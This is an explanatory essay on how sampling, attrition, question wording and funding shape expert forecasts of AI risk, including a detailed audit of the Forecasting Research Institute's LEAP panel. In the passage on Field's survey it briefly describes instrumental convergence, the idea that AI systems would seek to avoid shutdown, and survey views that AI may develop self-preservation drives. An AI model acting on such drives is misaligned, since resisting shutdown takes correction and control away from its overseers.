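When half of a group leaves, the median of those who remain is weak evidence about the whole group. The median for all 80 experts could be below or above every answer from the 39 who finished, because the 41 who left might all have given lower answers or all have given higher ones. Dropout matters much less for the superforecasters' results. Only 17 of the 89 left, so the median for all 89 must lie between the 28th and 45th lowest of the 72 finishers' answers, whatever the 17 would have answered.

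The organisers reduced this problem by including dropouts' forecasts in the relevant analyses. But they couldn't replace the dropouts in the debates, so many experts were missing from the stages meant to show whether the two groups could persuade each other. One participant thought their absence contributed to the lack of agreement, but that other causes mattered more.

In the summer of 2024, The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to *Deep Analysis*, the issues raised included whether the choice of experts was reasonable and whether the organisers had adequately considered attrition bias, which arises when people who leave differ from people who stay. *Deep Analysis* presents both as questions, so they may not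 have been the evaluators' own conclusions. It also lists as criticisms a lack of training for forecasters and confidence intervals that did not capture the uncertainty properly.

For extinction from all causes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was only twice the lower end for the superforecasters and five times the lower end for the generalists on long-run risks. The organisers calculated these intervals by resampling the people who took part, so the intervals show how much the median might vary among similar participants, but not how different it would be if other kinds of people had been recruited.

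### Participants referred by the funder

The organisers of the 2023 adversarial collaboration needed people who were worried about AI and could explain why. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, including people from the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the concerned group as domain experts referred by Open Philanthropy staff and "the broader Effective Altruism community". Several members of the group had strong public forecasting records on short-range questions.

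According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the organisers picked the skeptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had written good rationales and worked well with others.

This was a sensible way to study a disagreement. A random sample of AI researchers might have included many people with no firm view, and eight weeks of video calls between them would have shown little about why the two camps differ. Referrals from people who knew the field also made weak advocates for the concerned side less likely.

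The same method would be badly misleading as a survey of experts. The organisers looked for skeptics below 1% and concerned participants above 10%, so they chose a gap of at least tenfold before the project began. In practice the boundaries were looser, because the project's question was slightly broader than the tournament's and the organisers had to guess at the concerned group's views. The highest initial forecast among the skeptics was 3%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 4%.

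The concerned group's final median of 20% comes from eleven people whom the organisers chose partly because they were worried. A safety researcher known to put the risk at 3% would not have met the organisers' criteria. If the organisers had instead looked for people who put the risk above 30%, the median would almost certainly have been higher, even though no safety researcher would have changed their mind. A newspaper that called the 20% "what AI safety researchers think" would mislead its readers, because the figure depends on the organisers' selection criteria.

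### How one person can move the median

In a sharply divided group, replacing one person can change the headline number dramatically. Suppose an exercise has 21 forecasters, and each answers either 0.1% or 25%, the two groups' starting medians in the 2023 project. The median is the 11th lowest answer, so if 11 forecasters answer 0.1%, replacing one of them with someone who answers 25% raises the median from 0.1% to 25%.

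| Forecasters answering 0.1% | Forecasters answering 25% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| 11 | 10 | 0.1% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 11 | 25% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 16 | 25% | 19.1% |

Between the first and second rows, the organiser replaces five forecasters and the median does not change. Between the second and third, the organiser replaces one calm forecaster with a worried one. The median rises 250-fold, although the other 20 people and their opinions are the same. The mean rises by only about a tenth.

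The choice of participants can decide the forecast even if nobody picks them with a result in mind. Suppose 40% of suitable people would answer 25% and the rest would answer 0.1%. If the organiser picks 21 of them at random and reports the median, the worried forecasters will be the majority about 17% of the time, and the median will then be 25%. Otherwise it will be 0.1%.

Real groups usually have some people in the middle, which makes the jumps smaller. At the end of the 2023 project, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. The median of all 22 forecasts was 2.2%, halfway between the two. Removing one concerned participant would lower it to 2%, and removing one skeptic would raise it to 2.4%. The pooled median is fairly stable here only because those two people happened to be close together, and it describes the views of hardly anyone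 else in the project.

### Estimates from different pools

The table gathers median estimates of AI catastrophe from several pools. The questions differ, so only some of the rows are directly comparable.

| Pool | Event caused by AI | Median | How people entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Track record |
| Superforecasters, 2023 review of Carlsmith's report | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% | Track record |
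| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Open call and direct approaches, then screening |
| Machine-learning authors, AI Impacts survey of December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | Fixed list, about 10% replied |
| AI safety researchers and informed generalists, 2023 project | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | Referral, with high forecasts expected |
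| College graduates, asked for percentages | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | Public survey |
| Americans, poll described by Rethink Priorities | Extinction by 2100 | About 15% | Public survey |

Four of the rows concern extinction by 2100, and their medians range from 0.38% to about 15%, a factor of nearly 40. The order doesn't follow expertise, since one sample of the public gave a lower figure than the AI experts and the other, more than seven times higher than the first, gave a much higher one. A report that refers only to "the public" or "experts" leaves out much of what readers need to know. The graduates' 2% became 1 in 30 million when the organisers asked for odds, so even the comparable rows depend on the response scale.

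The machine-learning authors and the safety researchers answered questions about broader events than the superforecasters did, so part of the difference between the groups' forecasts comes from the question. Researchers would need to give all three groups the same question to separate its effect from that of the people answering.

Which pool of forecasters deserves the most weight depends partly on what kind of question AI risk is, and readers of the tournament's AI results disagreed about that. One argued that expertise matters more for AI than for geopolitics, where superforecasters built their reputation. Most people grew up with news about wars and elections, and there are many comparable cases in history, but AI is technical and the systems in question don't exist yet. Another reader replied that human extinction would require AI to win some kind of struggle against humanity, and that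 a software researcher has no special knowledge of wars or weapons. This reader would trust AI experts on what the next model can do, but not on whether it could build machines that take over the planet in a month.

Both arguments are reasonable, and early results don't settle whether to prefer superforecasters or domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* found that the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 tournament questions with known answers. Both did substantially better than educated members of the public, which is a reason to give the public's estimates less weight.

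### Whether familiarity informs people or selects them

People who know more about AI safety tend to be more worried about AI. If studying the subject reveals real dangers, a funder should prefer forecasters who have studied it. If people study it because they are already worried, well-read forecasters will mostly be people who found the arguments convincing.

Field surveyed 111 people who worked on machine learning or AI safety to see how familiarity with safety concepts relates to concern. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed were authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, or ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship.

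Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

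Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This may be true, but the correlations are modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of this correlation could come from a small group of safety researchers who know the terms and worry about the risks.

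Correlations of this kind are also hard to interpret. People who know the vocabulary of climate science are probably more worried about climate change, because their knowledge informed their view. People who know the vocabulary of homeopathy are probably more likely to believe in it, but they may have learned the words because they already believed. With the safety terms, someone can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the concept that predicts this.

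An experiment can separate the two explanations better than a correlation can. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so each text had about 22 readers, and the reading took less than five minutes. The result shows that a short text doesn't change many experts' minds, but not what a month of study would do.

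The 2023 project gave skeptics much more exposure to the arguments. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, yet the group's estimate barely moved, which is evidence against the idea that skeptics simply haven't heard the arguments. But the organisers had picked people who had forecast below 1% at a tournament where they had already debated the subject, so these skeptics were probably harder to persuade than most. Uncommitted researchers might react differently. A funder could test this by paying machine-learning authors to spend twenty hours on either the best safety research or the best criticism of it, with half assigned to each at random.

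No one has run such a study, and both explanations probably contain some truth. An organiser shouldn't dismiss informed forecasters as biased or uninformed ones as ignorant. Field found that the more concerned respondents had gaps in their knowledge too, as they were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to state the sampling frame, meaning exactly whom the organiser tried to reach. "AI experts" could mean thousands of conference authors or a few dozen acquaintances. AI Impacts can describe its frame in a sentence, and another team could repeat the survey. The tournament's mixture of advertisements, direct approaches and screening is much harder to reproduce. A clearly stated frame may still be wrong for the question, but readers can see that and object.

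Organisers should also publish how many people they invited, how many started and how many finished. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 700 would answer 0.1% and 300 would answer 25%. If 40 from the first group and 60 from the second reply, the response rate is 10% and the median is 25%, although most of the researchers would have answered 0.1%. If 800 reply, the median must be 0.1%, because at least 500 of them come from the first group.

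Field and AI Impacts both had response rates of about 10%, and only 3% of invited experts completed the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study. Rates this low leave open whether the results are biased, so the organiser needs evidence that the people who declined are similar to those who took part. One way to get it is to generously pay a random sample of those who declined to answer one question.

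Results for each subgroup are easy to produce and often more informative than the total. In Field's survey, academics' average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 3.27 on a five-point scale, and safety researchers' was 1.57. The average for the whole sample was 3.13, which indicates slight agreement. If half the sample had been safety researchers and half academics, the average would have been 2.42, which indicates clear disagreement. Readers who have the separate figures can calculate the average for any other mixture.

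Small subgroups are unreliable, though, and an organiser who looks through enough of them will find a striking result. The 20% of the tournament's superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median AI extinction risk of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. A funder that prefers low numbers could present this group as the best forecasters. The organiser should therefore choose the subgroups before seeing the answers. For AI forecasts, the obvious ways to divide participants are by field of work, affiliation with effective altruism, recruitment route, and whether they finished.

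With a quota, the organiser decides in advance how many people to recruit from each group. Pollsters set quotas for age and region using proportions from a census. There is no census of AI experts, so there is no correct share for safety researchers, and in a group of 21 the choice between ten and eleven worried forecasters could determine the median. Quotas are still useful for recruiting enough people from each camp to get a reliable median for it, as long as the organiser reports those medians separately and doesn't combine them.

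When a funder's staff nominate participants, the organiser can ask a prominent critic of the funder's position to nominate an equal number, then publish a separate median for each group. If the two medians are close, readers can worry less about the funder's role in recruitment. If they are far apart, either median quoted alone would reflect who chose the participants more than it reflects the risk.

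## Checking a current panel step by step

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) involves all of these design choices. Since June 2025 the institute has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI roughly once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. By July 2026 it had completed ten rounds, which it calls waves. In June 2026 it reported that the median expert expects AGI in 2050. The institute publishes a lot about how the panel works, so an outsider can check most of the steps behind that date.

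### Who pays, and for what

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) names two funders, Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, and its page about the grant exists in two versions. One describes a panel that will forecast the likelihood of "potentially harmful AI capabilities and developmental benchmarks". The other describes forecasts of "AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts, and other topics". Good Ventures, which funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, uses the second wording on its site.

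Neither version has a date, but the first calls the organiser the Forecasting Research "Initiative", which suggests a rougher and perhaps earlier draft. The different descriptions do not prove that the question list changed. The funder could have paid for forecasts of danger and then described them more neutrally, but the plan may also have broadened while the two organisations discussed it, or somebody may have corrected a careless summary. Both versions place the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, so the funder's reason for paying seems to have stayed the same. The grant proposal would show which explanation is right, but neither version includes it. Murphy and colleagues do not say how much Falls gave.

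The panel's experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. The second wave had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, so their pay came to roughly $59,000. At that rate, the whole grant would cover about 18 of the 36 waves in three years of monthly surveys, with nothing left for staff or prizes. The institute therefore needs other money, and may choose some topics with the next funder in mind. Outsiders may also find it harder to check the funder's role in future, since Coefficient Giving promises to keep its forecasting fund's page online only until the end of 2026.

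### Who writes the questions

Murphy and colleagues list seven sources of questions and topics: academic papers, technical and policy reports, prediction platforms, the public writings of leading AI figures, the institute's earlier research, an academic advisory board and the panelists themselves. The institute turns these ideas into questions with resolution criteria. In the first wave, for example, panelists described the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. The institute listed the most common answers and, in the next wave, asked what share of the panel would still consider each limitation serious in 2030.

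This places the panel towards the organiser's end of the scale of funder involvement. The report's co-authors also include ten academics from outside the institute, among them Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his skepticism about AI hype. This makes it less likely that the questions serve a single view of AI. However, the list doesn't show how many questions came from each source, which ones the institute rejected or whether a funder commented on drafts.

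Some questions clearly reflect the institute's interests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a post on the fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute explains that some experts expect AI to speed up its own development until its capabilities explode, and that it wrote the questions to get forecasts about that mechanism. This is a sensible research aim, but a panel that spends a month on the steps towards an explosion may take the idea more seriously than one that spends it on, say, the reliability of AI in hospitals.

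### Which topics the waves cover

| Wave | Main topics |
|---|---|
| 1 | General AI progress |
| 2 | AI in science and medicine |
| 3 | Adoption and effects on society |
| 4 | AI research and development, technology companies |
| 5 to 7 | Security and geopolitics, the economy, robotics |
| 8 | AGI dates and long-term impact |
| 9 | Major risks |
| 10 | Benefits |

The waves match the second description of the grant much better than the first. The institute did not devote a wave to major risks until May 2026, almost a year after the panel began. In the comments on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a team member explained that the institute usually studies risks in separate projects so that it can recruit people who know each danger well.

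Asking about risks and benefits in consecutive months also makes it less likely that readers will see only the harms when a programme on AI risk funds the panel. In the ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. In the tenth, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

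A rough calculation shows how either wave alone could mislead. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or at least 800 million people at today's population, so an extra eight percentage points of risk adds at least 64 million expected deaths by 2100. If the difference in deaths from the three diseases lasted for fifty years, rapid progress would save about 58 million lives. These sums are too crude for weighing AI's benefits against its dangers, since they leave out every other disease and count only the smallest possible catastrophe. But a funder that had paid for only one wave would have seen either a very large harm or a very large benefit, without the other.

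### How the questions define AGI and harm

In its AGI question, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two tests. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

This is a demanding definition, and it probably makes the forecast date later. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would fail if it were worse than the best tenth of air traffic controllers, for example. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count. In a footnote to the same post, the Forecasting Research Institute gives another definition, a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.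 This definition sets a higher human standard but no limit on cost, and the post does not explain the difference.

The event being forecast also happens only when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, which may not be when AGI arrives. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050. The people who vote may also change. The average expert in the first wave was 37 and will be 77 in 2065, and the institute has so far planned to run the panel for at least three years.

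A similar device caused a mistake in the first report. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The difference can be large, as titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is:

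0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scores this question by squared error, so 36% is her best answer. By the same reasoning, an expert with these expectations who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. One superforecaster on the panel admitted he had misread the question. The institute corrected its report, but nobody can tell which question each respondent was answering.

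Karger defended the format because the institute can score it in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. titotal suggested asking panelists directly for their own probability, then adding a second question that the institute could score. The same approach would also help with AGI. The 2026 question avoids confusing shares with chances by asking for a probability, but the answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

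The definition of harm in the ninth wave makes an even larger difference. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe by the same date, the medians were 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Depending on which definition it used, the institute could accurately report that experts think serious harm from AI is more likely than not or very unlikely.

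The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. This did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

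### Conditions and reference figures

The 2050 forecast is conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional probability by 80% gives the unconditional probability.

| Year | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Approximate chance without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
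| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although "a median year of 2050" sounds like 50%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily, that happens in about 2057, seven years later than the headline suggests. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement, but their median year was 2047, so their answers imply about a 40% chance by then.

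These are approximations, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The institute has both answers from each expert, so it could multiply them person by person and publish a more accurate median chance of AGI by 2050.

The harm question needs the same calculation. Assuming a major AI-driven harm event happens by 2050, the median expert put the chance that it happens by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that such an event happens by 2050 gives about a 31% chance that it happens by 2035.

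The catastrophe forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress. The text of the institute's post gives forecasts only for slow and rapid progress, so it has no overall estimate of the risk. By 2100, the risk is 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If each of those had a 25% chance, moderate progress had a 50% chance, and the risk under moderate progress were 5%, the overall risk would be 5.5%. These weights are invented, and the 23% from the first wave cannot replace them, because it is a share of votes. A newspaper that wants a single number has to choose between 2% and 10%, and 10% makes a more striking headline. The institute's headline comparison, that rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five, holds for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the medians are 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress, a factor of more than twelve.

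The names of the scenarios may also influence the answers. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. A commenter on titotal's post pointed out that Metaculus users did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. If that much progress counts as slow, respondents may treat it as the minimum and raise their other forecasts. One of the report's authors replied elsewhere that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

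The institute also shows panelists historical figures, two of which went out of date. One question asked what share of American working hours would involve generative AI, and panelists saw a starting figure of 2%. The researchers who had calculated it later gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the starting figure. A panelist who expected ninefold growth from 4.1% would have answered 37%, so the old figure may have lowered the forecast a great deal.

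In the eighth wave, panelists forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. They started from 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Most of the year's expected progress had therefore already happened, but panelists who answered before 8 May could not have known this.

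### Who received invitations and who answered

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It built a sampling frame for each of four fields, mostly from highly cited papers, conferences, company staff and research organisations, then widened all four to find enough people.

| Field | People in the widened frame | Completed at least one of the first three surveys | Share |
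|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The shares aren't exact response rates, because the institute may not have invited everyone in the frame. Even so, policy researchers were about three times as likely to take part as people in the industry. The table accounts for 280 of the 339 experts, and most of the others probably came through referrals. Invited experts recommended another 172 people, who had to meet the criteria of one of the institute's frames or have enough academic citations.

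Murphy and colleagues publish a comparison of the experts they invited with those who responded, which many organisers leave out. In the first wave, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Having more respondents with ties to effective altruism could raise estimates of risk, and the shortage of laboratory staff could make AGI forecasts later if people who build these systems expect faster progress. The institute gave underrepresented groups more weight and overrepresented groups less, and found no meaningful change in its main results.

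That is reassuring about the first three waves, whose questions mostly concerned progress and adoption. It is less reassuring about the catastrophe forecasts, since affiliation with effective altruism may affect views on whether AI will kill people far more than views on working hours. The institute's posts on AGI and major risks do not give results by affiliation. Reweighting, which now counts each laboratory employee who answered as about two, also assumes that those employees think like the ones who declined.

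The panel's composition does seem to affect risk forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. Using almost the same definition, LEAP's experts gave 10% when told to assume rapid progress and 2% when told to assume slow progress. The two exercises were four years apart, but LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers, and its organisers recruited far fewer of their experts through open calls.

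Keeping people on a monthly panel is difficult. According to Murphy and colleagues, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4%. These figures don't quite match the other published counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives 277 experts. A 23% fall to 277 would mean about 360 in the first wave, but only 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves. Perhaps the two documents count incomplete answers differently.

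When the institute repeated a question from the first wave nine months later, it handled dropout well by comparing only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times. On a ten-point scale of a technology's impact, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. People leaving the panel can't explain these rises.

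### Recruiting forecasters who expect transformation

In 2026 the institute's chief executive wrote that he had been "somewhat surprised" by how few experts predict the transformative effects that AI company leaders and AI safety researchers often discuss. Having so few made it hard to test the two views against each other. The institute now aims to collect more forecasts from people who expect such effects, so that it can make this comparison and prepare in case those people turn out to be more accurate.

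He has good reason to look for them. He says most forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. A panel with few people who expected rapid change will provide little evidence about who was right. Industry staff also answered less often than other invited experts, so the panel may be missing some of these people.

However, the institute would be choosing the new forecasters because of their answers. Suppose 60 of them join a panel of 300, and each expects AGI sooner than at least three quarters of the existing panelists do. The new median would fall between the 180th and 181st earliest of the 360 answers, which were the 120th and 121st earliest of the original 300. The headline year would probably move earlier even if no existing panelist had changed their mind, and a newspaper might report that experts now expect AGI sooner.

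The plan could therefore correct a gap in the pool or bias it, depending on how the institute reports the results. If it keeps the new group separate and publishes its median beside the main panel's, readers can compare the two and the main series stays intact. This fits the chief executive's description of the purpose as comparing worldviews. If the institute adds the group to the panel, it should give the group no more weight than such people have in the original sampling frame. It could also recruit an equal number of people who expect AI progress to stall. Recruiting people with good forecasting records on AI questions, whatever they now predict, would be more neutral, and the institute is already trying to identify its most accurate AI forecasters.

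### Summaries and full reports

The institute publishes a short post and a longer report on each wave, and the post reaches more people. The fifth wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of how well AI forecasts. In the post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group", with a median forecast of 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

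Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the post left out a warning in the longer report. Some forecasters thought the test favoured AI, because it compares new systems with a human score from 2024, includes many questions on weather, sport and finance, and gives AI repeated attempts. A superforecaster could therefore expect AI to win early and still think the win meant little. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, because it sells superforecasters' forecasts and recruited the superforecasters for this panel, but anyone can check its claim by comparing the post with the report.

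The longer reports also show where forecasters understood a question differently. In the second wave, experts forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In their written reasons, people with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help, while people with low forecasts required a contribution that mathematicians could not have made without AI. Some of the disagreement in the published figures therefore came from different readings of "substantially".

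### Checks for any published forecast

1. Find the funder in the full report and read the grant description. Note which programme paid and whether anyone has said who approved the questions.
2. Read the question as the forecasters saw it, including who decides whether the event has happened.
3. If the forecast has a condition, multiply it by the chance of that condition.
4. Look for other deadlines, thresholds and scenarios in the same survey, and see how far the number moves between them.
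5. Check the response scale, and any examples or starting figures on the page. See whether those figures were still current when people answered.
6. Find out how the organiser recruited people, how many it invited and how many finished. Look for separate results by group.
7. Compare the press summary with the full report, especially the forecasters' written reasons.
8. Before quoting the number, write one sentence that states who gave it, when, for what event, by what date and under what assumptions. If you can't complete the sentence, don't use the number.
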